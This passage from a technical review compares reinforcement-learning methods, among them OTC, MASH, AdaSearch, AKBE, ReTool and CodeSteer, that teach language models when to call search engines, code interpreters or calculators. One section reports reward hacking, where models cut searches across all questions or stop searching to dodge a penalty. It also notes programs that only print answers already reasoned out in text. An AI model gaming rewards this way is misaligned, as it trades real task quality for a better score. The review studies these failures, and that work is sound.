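Unlike Search-R1, CARL rewrites search results into short extracts, writes Python instead of tagged queries, and assigns credit by segment. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two does not isolate the effect of credit assignment, so they retrained the 3-billion-parameter model with one part changed at a time. A setting called λ controls how much later segments count towards a segment's credit. At 0, the credit depends only on the next boundary, and at 1, it depends on the final outcome.

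| Version (3 billion parameters) | Average on the three search datasets |
|---|---|
| CARL (λ = 0) | 35.4% |
| Query and extract share one advantage | 32.7% |
| λ = 0.5 | 31.1% |
| Critic warmed up on unsorted rollouts | 29.6% |
| λ = 1 | 26.0% |
| Credit by token, as in ordinary PPO | 25.1% |
| No critic warm-up | 25.1% |
| Search-R1 PPO | 24.8% |

With the extracts and the Python interface kept, either using coarser credit or skipping the warm-up removes almost the whole gain. Neither segment credit nor a trained critic seems to help here without the other, which makes sense because the difference between two bad predictions is mostly noise.

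This is good evidence that credit assignment matters, but it improves how the model uses tools as well as when it calls them. The version that merges the query and the extract loses 2.7 points, and most of that loss plausibly comes from using results less well. CARL cannot fully separate the two skills even in principle, because the choice to call and the wording of the query are in the same invoke segment and get the same advantage. Kumar and colleagues do not report call rates for these variants.

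On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, CARL averaged 0.04 calculator calls per problem and scored 91.5%. The untrained model scored 91.8% when told to use a tool every time. CARL had learned to solve almost all the problems without the calculator, and its accuracy was about the same.

### Charging for each search

A more direct approach is to penalize searches. *MASH* (Gul, Cardie and Goyal, 2025) rewards each rollout with 1 or 0 for correctness, multiplied by a discount for unnecessary searches. It compares several discounts, including one from the OTC method (Wang et al., 2025).

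The discount depends on the other rollouts for the same question. Let m be the number of searches in the rollout and n the fewest searches in any correct rollout of the group. The OTC discount is then

- 1, if m = n = 0
- cos(mπ / (2m + c)), if n = 0 and m > 0
- sin(mπ / (m + n)), if n > 0

where c is the maximum number of searches, here 5. If some rollout got the answer from memory, a correct rollout with one search earns cos(π/7), or about 0.90. If every correct rollout needed at least one search, the first search is free. Gul and colleagues also tried two harsher discounts. An exponential discount halved the reward for each extra search on single-fact questions, and a "strict" one gave nothing to a rollout that searched when another had succeeded from memory.

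They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on Natural Questions, where most questions need one fact, and on two datasets of multi-step questions. Each cell shows accuracy and the average number of searches.

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without search | 26.0% / 0 | 26.5% / 0 | 9.2% / 0 |
| Search-R1, no charge | 57.3% / 1.00 | 56.3% / 3.00 | 45.4% / 2.98 |
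| OTC | 58.9% / 1.00 | 44.8% / 0.81 | 39.6% / 1.57 |
| OTC discount with warm start | 59.8% / 1.00 | 55.4% / 1.14 | 46.0% / 1.60 |
| Strict discount with warm start | 56.4% / 0.64 | 53.3% / 1.10 | 46.2% / 1.64 |
| Strict discount, no warm start | 52.4% / 0.49 | 27.0% / 0 | 10.4% / 0 |

The warm start is a short round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. A larger Qwen model wrote 1,000 worked examples per dataset, each with zero to two searches. The number of searches was assigned at random, regardless of what either model knew, and 35% of the examples ended in a wrong answer. The warm start was meant only to make the model being trained try different numbers of searches.

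OTC and the strict version with a warm start both average 1.13 searches per question across the three datasets, but the strict version is 4.2 points more accurate. On HotpotQA, OTC searched exactly once on 80% of questions and almost never twice, although many of them need two facts. The warm-started model with the strict discount searched at least twice on 36%. Most of the improvement over OTC seems to come from searching again when a question needs it, a skill that the penalty on searches had kept the model from learning.

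The strict version made about half as many searches as Search-R1, which had no penalty for searching, but its accuracy was one point lower on average. That is a good trade for anyone who pays for searches.

The value of the model's search decisions is clearest on Natural Questions. With the mild discount, the warm-started model searched once on practically every question and scored 59.8%. With the strict discount, it skipped 36% of searches and scored 56.4%, a drop of 3.4 points. Skipping a random 36% would have lowered the score by about 12 points, if the score of the model trained without search is a fair measure of what this model can answer from memory. The model therefore chose well which searches to skip, but still scored slightly lower than if it had skipped none.

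Gul and colleagues also tested this judgement by removing the search engine and treating any attempt to search as "I don't know". On Natural Questions, the strict model attempted to search on 85% of the questions that the untrained model always got wrong and 19% of those it always got right. They compared it with a model trained by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of a better and a worse response. For questions the model could answer, the better response was the correct answer and the worse one was "I abstain". For other questions, the order was reversed. This model abstained on about 85% and 13% of the same two groups, so training on explicit labels separated them slightly better. However, it could not search, and its accuracy over all questions was 22%.

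### How a model can game the charge

Penalizing searches should teach a model to skip unnecessary ones, but the model can also reduce the penalty by searching less on every question. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, call this reward hacking. When they trained Qwen3-4B with OTC, searches per multi-step question fell from 3.16 to 2.06 and accuracy fell from 45.4% to 41.3%. Accuracy hardly changed on single-fact questions, where one search is usually enough.

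Part of the trouble is that even a small penalty for searching can have a large effect. When every rollout in a group is correct, GRPO magnifies a tiny penalty just as it magnified Ye and colleagues' format score, so in that case a 5% penalty discourages searching as strongly as a 100% one. Some of this discouragement carries over to questions where the model needs to search.

The size of the search penalty does matter in groups that contain wrong answers. For example, on a question that the model mostly can't answer from memory, a group might have four rollouts that search, three of them right, and four that answer from memory, one of them right by luck. The next table shows the sum of the advantages of the four rollouts that searched.

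| Discount | Reward for a correct rollout with one search | Total advantage of the searching rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | +2.00 |
| OTC | 0.90 | +1.84 |
| Exponential (one half) | 0.50 | +0.72 |
| Strict | 0 | −1.51 |

Under the strict discount, one lucky guess is enough to teach the model not to search, even on a question where searching triples its chance of success.

The worst outcome is that the model stops searching entirely, which happened on both multi-step datasets when Gul and colleagues used the strict discount without a warm start. Early in training, the model searches clumsily and seldom reaches correct answers that way, so a penalty makes searching look worse than guessing. Once the model has stopped searching, no rollout contains a search, so it cannot learn that searching would have helped. Accuracy on HotpotQA ended at 27.0%, about the same as for a model trained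 without a search engine.

Models can also collapse into asking for help on every question. When Gul and colleagues replaced the search engine with a helper that always returned the correct answer, every model learned to do this within 50 training steps, whatever the penalty for asking. Answering known questions from memory would have earned the full reward, but always asking was easier to discover. The search engine's imperfections had apparently been pushing the models to rely on memory where they could.

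### Training recall, search and the decision separately

*AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains the decision whether to search in a separate stage. The first stage teaches a model to solve problems with and without search. For each question, the model makes one group of attempts from memory and another with a search engine. Each group gets an ordinary outcome reward, and GRPO compares attempts only within a group.

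The second stage trains only the decision. The model attempts each training question several times from memory, and the question gets the label "yes" if at least half of the attempts succeed. Given a new prompt, the model then reasons about whether it knows enough and answers yes or no, with a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label. In use, the model makes this decision first and then gets the prompt for the mode it chose.

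This design comes close to testing the question directly, because the model's skill with search and memory stays roughly fixed while its decision about which to use changes. After the first stage, the model did about as well with search as a model trained only to search, and about as well from memory as one trained only to answer from memory. The second stage did not make it worse in either mode.

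AdaSearch was slightly less accurate than Search-R1 but made 34–38% fewer searches. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, AdaSearch scored 36.0% over seven datasets, compared with 38.1% for a Search-R1 model that searched on almost every question. With a Llama model of the same size, the scores were 39.0% and 40.7%.

These decisions were still much better than chance. A Qwen model trained without search scored 23.1%, so replacing a random 36% of searches with answers from memory would have lowered the score to about 32.7%. AdaSearch avoided roughly three points of that drop but still lost about two.

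Lin and colleagues grade search decisions with an F1 score, which combines the share of unsearched questions that the model could answer from memory with the share of answerable questions on which it did not search. AdaSearch scored 54.0 with Qwen, and Search-R1 scored 0.1 because it almost never skipped a search. When Lin and colleagues raised the share of attempts that must succeed for a question to count as answerable from memory, the model searched more, and accuracy rose while F1 fell. This can happen because F1 counts an unneeded search as an error even if it is harmless or slightly helpful. Even with AdaSearch, only 45% of the answers given without a search were correct.

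They also tested three rewards that train the decision and the problem-solving together:

- A plain charge took 0.05 off the reward of a correct answer for each search. Accuracy fell to 33.2%, and the model often skipped searches it needed. Only 36% of its unsearched answers were correct.
- A reward tied to measured knowledge gave a bonus of 0.5 for searching on questions that the model had mostly failed from memory and for not searching on the others. This scored 34.1%. Lin and colleagues suspect that the labels went out of date, because they measured the model's knowledge before training and training changed it.
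- IKEA, an earlier method, combines a charge for searches in correct rollouts with a bonus for searching in wrong ones. It scored 35.3%.

All three lost more accuracy than AdaSearch did. None has a stage that leaves problem-solving alone, so their losses may come from worse searching as well as worse decisions.

### Probing with and without tools during training

Chen and colleagues avoid stale labels by measuring, at every training step, which questions the model can answer from memory. Their method, AKBE (Agentic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement), runs two sets of rollouts for each question, one with the search engine and one without. It then picks one successful rollout and adds a small amount of supervised training on it, leaving the reward unchanged.

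| | A rollout without tools succeeds | No rollout without tools succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A rollout with tools succeeds** | Train on a correct answer from memory | Train on the correct rollout with the fewest calls |
| **No rollout with tools succeeds** | Train on a correct answer from memory | No extra training |

Adding AKBE to reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B raised accuracy by 1.85 percentage points, averaged over seven datasets with equal weight, and cut calls by 18%. More than a third of the accuracy gain comes from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, so its 4.8-point gain amounts to six more correct answers. The paper's own group averages rose by 1.4 points on multi-step questions and 0.9 on single-fact questions. When Chen and colleagues added AKBE to three other training algorithms, multi-step accuracy rose by about half a point or less each time.

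Their ablation on multi-step questions is the most useful part for separating the two skills.

| Extra training on | Accuracy | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (GRPO alone) | 45.4% | 3.16 |
| Answers from memory only | 43.6% | 2.15 |
| Shortest successful searches only | 46.0% | 2.85 |
| Both | 46.9% | 2.60 |

Training the model only to skip calls cut them by a third but lowered accuracy. Training it only on its most efficient successful searches slightly raised accuracy and slightly reduced calls. Adding answers from memory to that training data raised accuracy by another 0.8 points, so learning when to skip a search may have helped. But practising correct answers from memory can also improve recall. Chen and colleagues report that the model answered more questions without tools as training went on, but they do not separate the effect of better recall from that of better decisions.

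The rule for what counts as known is again generous. A model that answers a question correctly only 10% of the time has a 57% chance of getting it right at least once in eight attempts from memory, in which case AKBE trains it to answer that question from memory. The searches in the top right of the grid limit this tendency, which would explain why accuracy drops without them. Accuracy also fell sharply when Chen and colleagues gave the extra training more weight.

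### What the controls hold fixed

The next table compares each method with a search agent that the same researchers trained on outcome reward alone. The models, datasets and scoring differ across rows, so the table is more reliable for seeing whether a method did better or worse than its baseline than for ranking the methods against each other.

| Method | Signal for the decision | Change in accuracy | Change in searches | Does a control hold use quality fixed? |
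|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARL, 7B | Change in predicted success at each boundary | +6.7 points | −16% | No; forced searches on 200 easy questions come closest |
| OTC, as run by Gul and colleagues | Mild charge per unnecessary search | −5.3 points | −52% | No |
| MASH, strict | Harsh charge after a warm start | −1.0 point | −52% | No; the warm start also teaches repeated searching |
| Knowledge bonus, as run by Lin and colleagues | Bonus for matching measured knowledge | −4.0 points | Similar to AdaSearch | No |
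| AdaSearch, Qwen 3B | Separate stage for a yes-or-no choice | −2.1 points | −34% to −38% (both models) | Roughly, because the first stage fixes problem-solving |
| AKBE, Qwen3-4B | Comparison of rollouts with and without tools | +1.85 points | −18% | No; the ablation separates the signals only |

Accuracy rises only with CARL and AKBE, whose training signals also teach the model to search better. In AdaSearch, where the model's ability to search stays about the same, better decisions cut searches by a third but lower accuracy by about two points. An agent that always searches is hard to beat on these datasets because an unnecessary search rarely makes a correct answer wrong, so better decisions can add little accuracy. With a more harmful tool, such as the interpreter that lowered ReTool-32B's score on school maths, the same training might well raise accuracy.

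## What do models trained to run code learn?

Unlike a search engine, a code interpreter mostly returns results that the model could in principle have worked out in writing. So a model deciding whether to write a program is choosing between two ways of computing an answer, rather than between remembering a fact and looking it up.

As a computation gets longer, working through it in text becomes less reliable than running code. If a model gets each written step right 99.9% of the time, it will finish a 100-step calculation without an error about 90% of the time, but a 1,000-step calculation only about 37% of the time. An interpreter doesn't make these errors, though the model can still write the wrong program or misread the output.

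*Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (2024) reports that GPT-4o with OpenAI's code interpreter tended to multiply small numbers in text and large ones with code. These choices were fairly sensible, but on multiplications of medium difficulty, it often used text when it needed code and got the answer wrong.

### ToRL and ReTool

In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 28,740 competition problems, without worked examples of tool use. The training loop resembles Search-R1's, except that the model writes Python instead of queries and gets back the program's output or error message. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and GRPO compares 16 rollouts of each problem.

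Two settings limit what ToRL can show about how models decide when to run code. ToRL prompts the model to combine reasoning with programs on every problem, so a model that simply follows instructions better will write more code. By default, the interpreter ran only one program per rollout, because waiting for code slowed training. A training step took 118 seconds on average without code and 237 with one call. Allowing a second call raised the smaller model's average accuracy by about 2 points.

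Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, started from an instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They first fine-tuned it on written solutions in which they had replaced hand calculations with programs and their outputs, and the model first learned where to use code from these examples. They then trained it using PPO with the same reward of 1 or −1, and did not reward code just for running.

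The table shows accuracy on AIME problems.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ToRL, 7B | 43.3% | 30.0% |
| Reinforcement learning without the interpreter, 7B | about 29% | – |
| ReTool, 32B | 67.0% | 49.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on text only, 32B | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| ReTool's fine-tuning only, with the interpreter | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| The 32B model before any of this training | 26.7% | – |

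ToRL's 14-point lead on AIME 2024 is about four of the 30 problems, and Li and colleagues scored only one deterministic answer per problem. Feng and colleagues averaged 32 runs, so the 27-point lead they report over text-only training is more reliable. Their model also trained for fewer updates, 400 compared with 1,080 for the text-only model.

Both leads combine the value of having an interpreter with the value of learning to use it. Neither paper reports the finished model's score with the interpreter switched off, so we can't separate the two. Zeng and colleagues tested ReTool-32B with and without the interpreter, but their results can't be used to separate them either. Their AIME scores were far below those in the table, so their test conditions must have been different.

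### More code, better code and earlier code

Both groups tracked how their models used code during training. The last column gives the most that each change can show by itself.

| | ToRL, 7B | ReTool, 32B | Possible evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses containing code | From 40% to 80% in 100 steps | Rose to about 98% | More calling |
| Programs that run | Share rose | Total rose from about 1,000 to 5,000 | Better use for ToRL; partly more calling for ReTool |
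| Length of the code | – | Nearly five times as many lines | More ambitious use |
| Position of the code | More of it before the final answer | Starts earlier in the response | Different timing within a solution |

If training improved a model's choice of when to use code, its call rate would rise on problems where code helps and stay level or fall on the others. Neither group sorted problems by whether the model could solve them in text, so the rise in ToRL's call rate from 40% to 80% could have come equally from both kinds of problem.

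ReTool ends up calling code on about 98% of problems, so choosing which problems get a call can add very little. When the decision is simply whether to call, the covariance between calling and benefit is the share of problems with a call, times the share without one, times the difference in average benefit between the two groups. If code helps by 50 points more on the problems where the model calls it than on the rest, choosing where to call adds 0.98 × 0.02 × 50, or about 1 point. With the same difference in benefit, it would add 8 points at ToRL's call rate of 80% and 12 points at a rate of 40%.

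*When to Trust Tools?* (2026) argues that supervised training ties models to the patterns in their examples, so they often fail to adapt to a problem's difficulty, and presents reinforcement learning as the remedy. But ReTool's call rate shows little sign of such adaptation, at least on competition problems.

The evidence that models learn to use code better is stronger. A growing share of ToRL's programs ran without errors, and its correct answers came with working code more often than its wrong ones. In one ReTool transcript, a program failed because it called a function named "greedy" that the model had defined elsewhere. The model read the error message, put the definition in the same program and ran it again. Feng and colleagues say their training data contained no explicit examples of such repairs, but they do not count how often the model repaired its code before and after training.

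They found that among responses with wrong answers, the share whose last program ran successfully fell during training. As the model learned to solve the easier problems, the problems it still got wrong probably needed harder programs, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse at writing code.

Researchers can also reward working code directly. Li and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward when code failed to run, but accuracy did not improve. They suspect that the penalty favoured trivial programs that were unlikely to fail. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes another method, THOR, that rewards both successful execution at each step and the final answer. Rewarding execution teaches a model how to use code but not when to use it, since a program can run without errors on a problem that didn't need one.

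Feng and colleagues take the earlier calls as a sign that the model learned when to use its tool. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) provides a good test of that interpretation because it deliberately changed when a model ran code. The model, Qwen3-8B, tended to reason at length in text and run code near the end. Lin and Xu first added a reward bonus for running code early, but training collapsed. GRPO had magnified the bonus in groups where every answer was correct, as it had magnified Ye and colleagues' format score.

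They then left the reward alone and adjusted the advantage of each correct rollout that contained code:

A = A_correct + clip[δ × (p − mean p) / mean L, −k × A_correct, k × A_correct]

Here p is the position of the first call, L is the length of the response, δ is a negative number, and the clip function limits the adjustment to a fraction k of the original advantage. In an example with δ = −2 and k = 0.7, the first call comes at token 4,000 on average and the average response is 8,000 tokens long. A correct rollout with an original advantage of 1 then gets 1.7 if its first call is at token 1,000 and 0.3 if it is at token 7,000. The adjustment can't exceed 70% of the original advantage, so training never penalizes a correct answer for running code late.

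As intended, the method moved the first call from about token 4,000 to token 1,000 and raised the average number of programs per problem from 1.3 to 3.3. On one hard problem, the median number of calls rose from 2 to 13. Lin and Xu inspected many transcripts and found no dummy programs written just to earn the bonus, so the model was running real code earlier and more often. However, its accuracy on AIME 2025 was statistically indistinguishable from before. ReTool's shift towards earlier code is therefore not evidence of better decisions unless something else connects it to accuracy.

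### Countdown with a calculator

A smaller experiment compares training with and without a tool more cleanly. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, with a calculator as the tool. They began with supervised examples. If a solution contained an arithmetic mistake, they inserted a calculator call that corrected it and had a model continue from there. If the solution was right, they added a call to confirm it.

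They then trained the models with a reward for the final answer. RLOO, one of their algorithms, compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. The table shows the share of 1,024 new puzzles that each model solved in one attempt.

| | No calculator | Calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 26.4% | 35.8% |
| RLOO, 100 steps | 50.6% | 56.6% |
| RLOO, 200 steps | – | 60.7% |
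| DAPO, 100 steps | – | 66.0% |

Over the same 100 steps of RLOO, the model with a calculator gained 20.8 points and the model without one gained 24.2, so the first model's lead shrank from 9.4 points to 6.0. As with crop-and-zoom, most of the improvement didn't depend on the tool. This comparison is less direct, though, because each column shows a separately trained model.

Reinforcement learning mainly made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve sometimes. With DAPO, its single-attempt success rate rose by 30.2 points, but its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rose only from 73.7% to 76.6%. The model learned nothing from puzzles on which every rollout failed, and DAPO discarded 60.7% of the groups of rollouts because they were all right or all wrong.

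During RLOO, the number of calculator calls that ran successfully rose from below one per rollout to about one. Xu and Wang conclude that training encourages calls when they are beneficial. But they do not compare call rates between puzzles the model could solve unaided and puzzles it could not. Most of their supervised examples contain exactly one call, so the model may instead have learned to follow that pattern more consistently.

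Xu and Wang's own example, a puzzle to make 44 from 99, 11, 46 and 48, illustrates the problem. The model trained without a calculator failed all 16 attempts, and the one with a calculator succeeded in four. In the successful transcript they print, the model worked out in text that 99 − 11 = 88, 48 − 46 = 2 and 88 / 2 = 44. It then called the calculator, which returned 44 and confirmed the solution the model already had.

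### Choosing among several tools

An agent with many tools also has to decide which one to use. In *OpenForge RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model on everyday office tasks such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets. They trained it inside harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools and manage its context. The model first learned from 892 successful runs by a stronger model, then was trained with reinforcement learning on 343 tasks.

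Yu and colleagues compared 100 runs from before the reinforcement learning with 100 from after. In a harness called ZeroClaw, calls to the shell, a general-purpose tool that runs any command, fell from 22.6% to 13.9% of all tool calls. Calls to dedicated tools, such as those for a particular service, replaced them.

This is some of the better evidence that outcome reward changes a choice. The success rate rose modestly in this harness, from 44.5% to 48.5%, and successful runs used the shell less even before reinforcement learning, so the higher success rate alone could have lowered average shell use. But the shell's share also fell within successful runs, from 13.2% to 5.6%. The choice is only about which tool to call, though, since the model would have called one either way.

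In a second harness, OpenAI's Codex, Yu and colleagues measured habits that matter in long tasks. Two of those that improved concern errors:

- Self-verification is the share of changes that the model checks afterwards, for example by listing the tasks after creating one.
- Error recovery is the share of runs with at least one failed command that still complete the task.

Self-verification measures a behaviour directly. Error recovery is a less certain measure of repair because it rises whenever the model gets better at the tasks in general, and overall success in this harness rose from 21.1% to 32.5%. Error recovery remained the weakest of the five abilities measured, and the researchers suspect that reinforcement learning alone may not be enough to teach it.

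### Solutions too long to write out

Lin and Xu also offer a formal argument for why an interpreter helps. It starts from a model's support, the set of complete outputs the model has any chance of producing. Earlier theory holds that reinforcement learning on text can only shift probability among outputs already in the support. Since an output with a one-in-a-trillion chance is useless in practice, Lin and Xu count only outputs whose probability is at least a threshold ε.

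Suppose a solution must contain the output of a random function, written as m binary digits. A model with a tool can look the output up, but the same model without the tool has to guess it:

P(solution in text) = P(solution with the tool) × 2^(−m)

With 20 digits, the text model is about a million times less likely than the tool user to produce the solution. For any threshold ε between the two probabilities, the solution is within the tool user's reach but outside the text model's.

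Lin and Xu's second argument is more useful because random functions are rare in maths problems. It groups outputs by strategy, meaning the algorithm they carry out. A strategy is feasible under a budget of B tokens if the model has some chance of carrying it out within B tokens, counting the prompt, the model's output and the tool's replies. A program that checks every number up to ten million takes a few dozen tokens, but a model working in text must write out every check. At ten tokens per check, it would reach the 16,384-token limit in their experiments after about 1,600 numbers. For any budget, there is a problem large enough that the program fits within the budget but the written-out checks do not.

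The argument has two practical limits. First, it applies to particular strategies for solving a problem, and a shorter strategy may reach the same answer. No model could add up the numbers from one to ten million one at a time in text, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer in a line. Second, code uses few tokens only when the data have a short description. Lin and Xu give the example of a thousand linear equations with a thousand unknowns. If the million coefficients follow no rule and the problem states them all, they alone would exceed the token budget, with or without an interpreter.

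Within those limits, the argument shows that having an interpreter is valuable, but not that a model learns when to use one. To prove that a model with a tool can still do everything a text model can, Lin and Xu assume that it can decline to call the tool, so the proof treats choosing well only as a possibility. A trained model that runs code on 98% of problems assigns little probability to text-only solutions, some of which could fall below the threshold. The token-budget theorem would also hold for a model that called the tool at random.

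Their experiment has a similar gap, because it cannot separate the effect of the interpreter from that of the training. They compared text-only Qwen3-8B with a copy that had both an interpreter and reinforcement learning, giving each model 256 attempts at each of 512 hard problems. The trained copy alone solved 15.4% of the 512 problems, and the text model alone solved 1.8%.

A Gemini model also rated how well each problem suited a standard algorithm. The trained copy's lead was largest on the most suitable problems, but it was still about 9 points on the least suitable. In one transcript, the model guessed a constant from a simple case, used code to test the guess on other cases, and then looked for a proof. If code helps with nearly every kind of problem, a model loses little by always using it.

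### Training the choice between code and text

Measuring the benefit of choosing between code and text requires tasks on which code sometimes does worse. In *CodeSteer*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled 37 such tasks, including Sudoku, word puzzles, multiplication and planning. GPT-4o attempted the tasks, while a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters told it whether to use code or text. In the simplest version, the small model made one choice per question. In the full version, called CodeSteer, the small model also reviewed each answer and could ask for another attempt, up to five rounds.

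The scores below are averages over the tasks, with the best result by any method on each task counted as 100.

| How GPT-4o solved the tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Always text | 52.1 |
| Always code | 69.6 |
| OpenAI's interpreter, with GPT-4o choosing | 70.5 |
| The small model chooses once | 77.9 |
| CodeSteer, several rounds | 86.4 |

GPT-4o did barely better when it chose whether to use code than when it always used code. When the choice was trained, the score was 8.3 points higher than with code every time, and the lead was 8.9 points on nine tasks that were not in the training data.

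Using whichever of text and code scored higher on each task, chosen in hindsight, would score 75.4, 5.8 points more than always using code. The small model can do better than this because it chooses question by question. But on five tasks, its score exceeded the text and code scores added together, which is impossible by only selecting between those two sets of answers. On one string-editing task, for example, text scored 0, code 64 and the trained choice 85. These excesses account for about 2.8 points of the 8.3-point gain, so at least a third of the gain must come from something other than choosing between text and code, such as different prompts or luck.

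The choice itself therefore accounts for at most 5.5 points. By contrast, AdaSearch's decisions lowered its score by about two points compared with searching almost every time. The difference makes sense because a wrong choice can greatly reduce accuracy on these tasks. On multiplication, GPT-4o scored 8% in text and 100% with code, but on a puzzle about arranging items in a line, it scored 84% in text and 60% with code. Always using code would lose many points on tasks like the second.

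CodeSteer's further 8.5 points come mostly from better use of code. One of its two checks has GPT-4o write code to test its current answer, and without this check the score fell to 75.0. Chen and colleagues added the other check, which tests whether a program computes anything, because GPT-4o often wrote programs that only printed an answer it had reasoned out in text. Counting calls would include these programs as tool use, even though running them computed nothing.

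Later work on the same tasks has looked more at how models reason with code. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) compares strong and weak models by the words and reasoning habits in their solutions.

### What developers say about their models

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said it had trained the model on both how and when to use tools. Feng and colleagues at ByteDance make the same claim for ReTool. This kind of training has since become standard. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) already describes reasoning with tools as a baseline feature of advanced agents.

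Benchmark scores with and without tools cannot test the claim that models learn when to run code. Three hypothetical models each face 50 easy and 50 hard problems. Without tools, each model has a 90% chance of solving an easy problem and a 20% chance of solving a hard one. Running code does not change the chance of solving an easy problem.

| | Calls on easy problems | Calls on hard problems | Success on hard problems with a call | Score without tools | Score with tools |
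|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 100% | 100% | 60% | 55 | 75 |
| Calls only when it helps | 0% | 100% | 60% | 55 | 75 |
| Calls at random | 50% | 50% | 100% | 55 | 75 |

All three models gain 20 points from the tool. Only the second chooses well when to use it, and the third uses code best but misses half of its opportunities to use it. Comparing the two scores before and after training would not distinguish these cases either, because a larger gap could come from better programs, more calls or better-placed calls.

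A proper test would repeat Wu and colleagues' comparison of forbidden, required and optional calls, and check whether the model, when calls are optional, runs code on the problems where code makes the most difference. Showing that training caused the result would also require testing the model from before that training, and only the developer has that version of a closed model like o3.

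## Does the model already know when it needs a tool?

Comparing a model's behavior when tool calls are forbidden, required and optional shows what it does but not why. When a model skips a search it needed, it may have had no internal signal that it lacked the fact, or it may have had a signal that didn't affect its decision. Training would have to create the signal in the first case, but only connect it to the decision in the second. Several groups have tried to distinguish these cases by examining the model's activations before it writes its first word.

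### Linear probes

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state, which is 4,096 numbers long in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these lists. Given a hidden state h, it computes

P(need) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. To train the probe, researchers have the model answer questions without tools, note which ones it gets wrong, and adjust w and b until those questions tend to score high. The language model stays unchanged. If the probe then does well on new questions, the hidden state must contain information that predicts failure. That information must also be fairly easy to extract, because the probe does little more than multiply and add.

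*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* tested such probes on six Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Its benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 task types at three difficulty levels. The tasks range from small sums to trillion-scale arithmetic, and from the capital of France to facts about invented places. Without tools, the models solved an average of 69% of the easy tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones.

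The probe used the hidden states of the prompt's last token from all layers together. On 2,250 new tasks, its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a random task that needed a tool scores higher than a random task that did not, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When trained on only 90 labelled tasks, the probe still reached at least 0.81 on every model.

### How often action and need disagree

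Cheng and colleagues compared probes with the models' behavior. They added 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, to their 4,000 arithmetic problems. As before, a question counted as needing a tool if the model failed one of ten unaided attempts. The four models then chose whether to use a calculator for arithmetic or a search engine for TruthfulQA. The first three columns below are calculated from the published counts.

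| | Questions that needed a tool | Called when needed | Called when not needed | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arithmetic** | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 76% | 45% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 15% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 26% | 14% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% | 25% | 31% | 54.0% |
| **TruthfulQA** | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 32% | 18% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 31% | 40% | 34% | 41.8% |
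| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 43% | 21% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27% | 26% | 17% | 32.8% |

On arithmetic, nearly all of Qwen3-8B's errors were needless calls, while the other three models more often skipped calls they needed. A fixed tendency to call tools too often or too rarely doesn't explain this, because both Qwen models made mostly the opposite error on TruthfulQA. In seven of the eight rows, the model called more often when it needed the tool than when it didn't, so its choices were better than random. They were still poor, because in seven of the eight rows the model would have had a lower mismatch if it had never called a tool (the first column gives that mismatch).

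At least on arithmetic, the probes predicted the need for a tool better than the models' actual calls did. Cheng and colleagues score the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction and is not inflated when one answer is much more common than the other. For most of the models, the need probe scored above 0.4 on arithmetic across broad regions of the middle and late layers. By the same measure, the models' actual calls correlated with need at 0.22 for Qwen3-8B, about 0.15 for the next two models and slightly below zero for the smallest Llama.

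On TruthfulQA, the need probe passed 0.4 at far fewer positions. The same was true for Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, where the probe reached that level at 86% of the positions tested for arithmetic and 40% for TruthfulQA.

### From recognising need to acting on it

To locate the errors, Cheng and colleagues checked whether each question needed a tool, whether the need probe predicted this from the last layer, and whether the model made a call. A mismatch between need and action occurs when the probe's prediction is wrong and the model acts in line with it, or when the prediction is right and the model acts against it. If the prediction is wrong and the model acts against it, the errors cancel. In most mismatches for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the model acted against a correct prediction, which Cheng and colleagues call a knowing-doing gap.

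Another of their experiments allows a check on questions the probe had not been trained on. They forced the call marker whenever the probe predicted that a tool was needed and blocked it otherwise, so any remaining mismatch between the model's action and the actual need came from the probe's errors. Even if the model's free choices had also been mismatched on every question the probe got wrong, the rest of the original mismatches must have occurred when the model acted against a correct prediction.

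| Held-out questions | Mismatch, model choosing | Mismatch, probe choosing | Smallest possible share from acting against a correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 77% |
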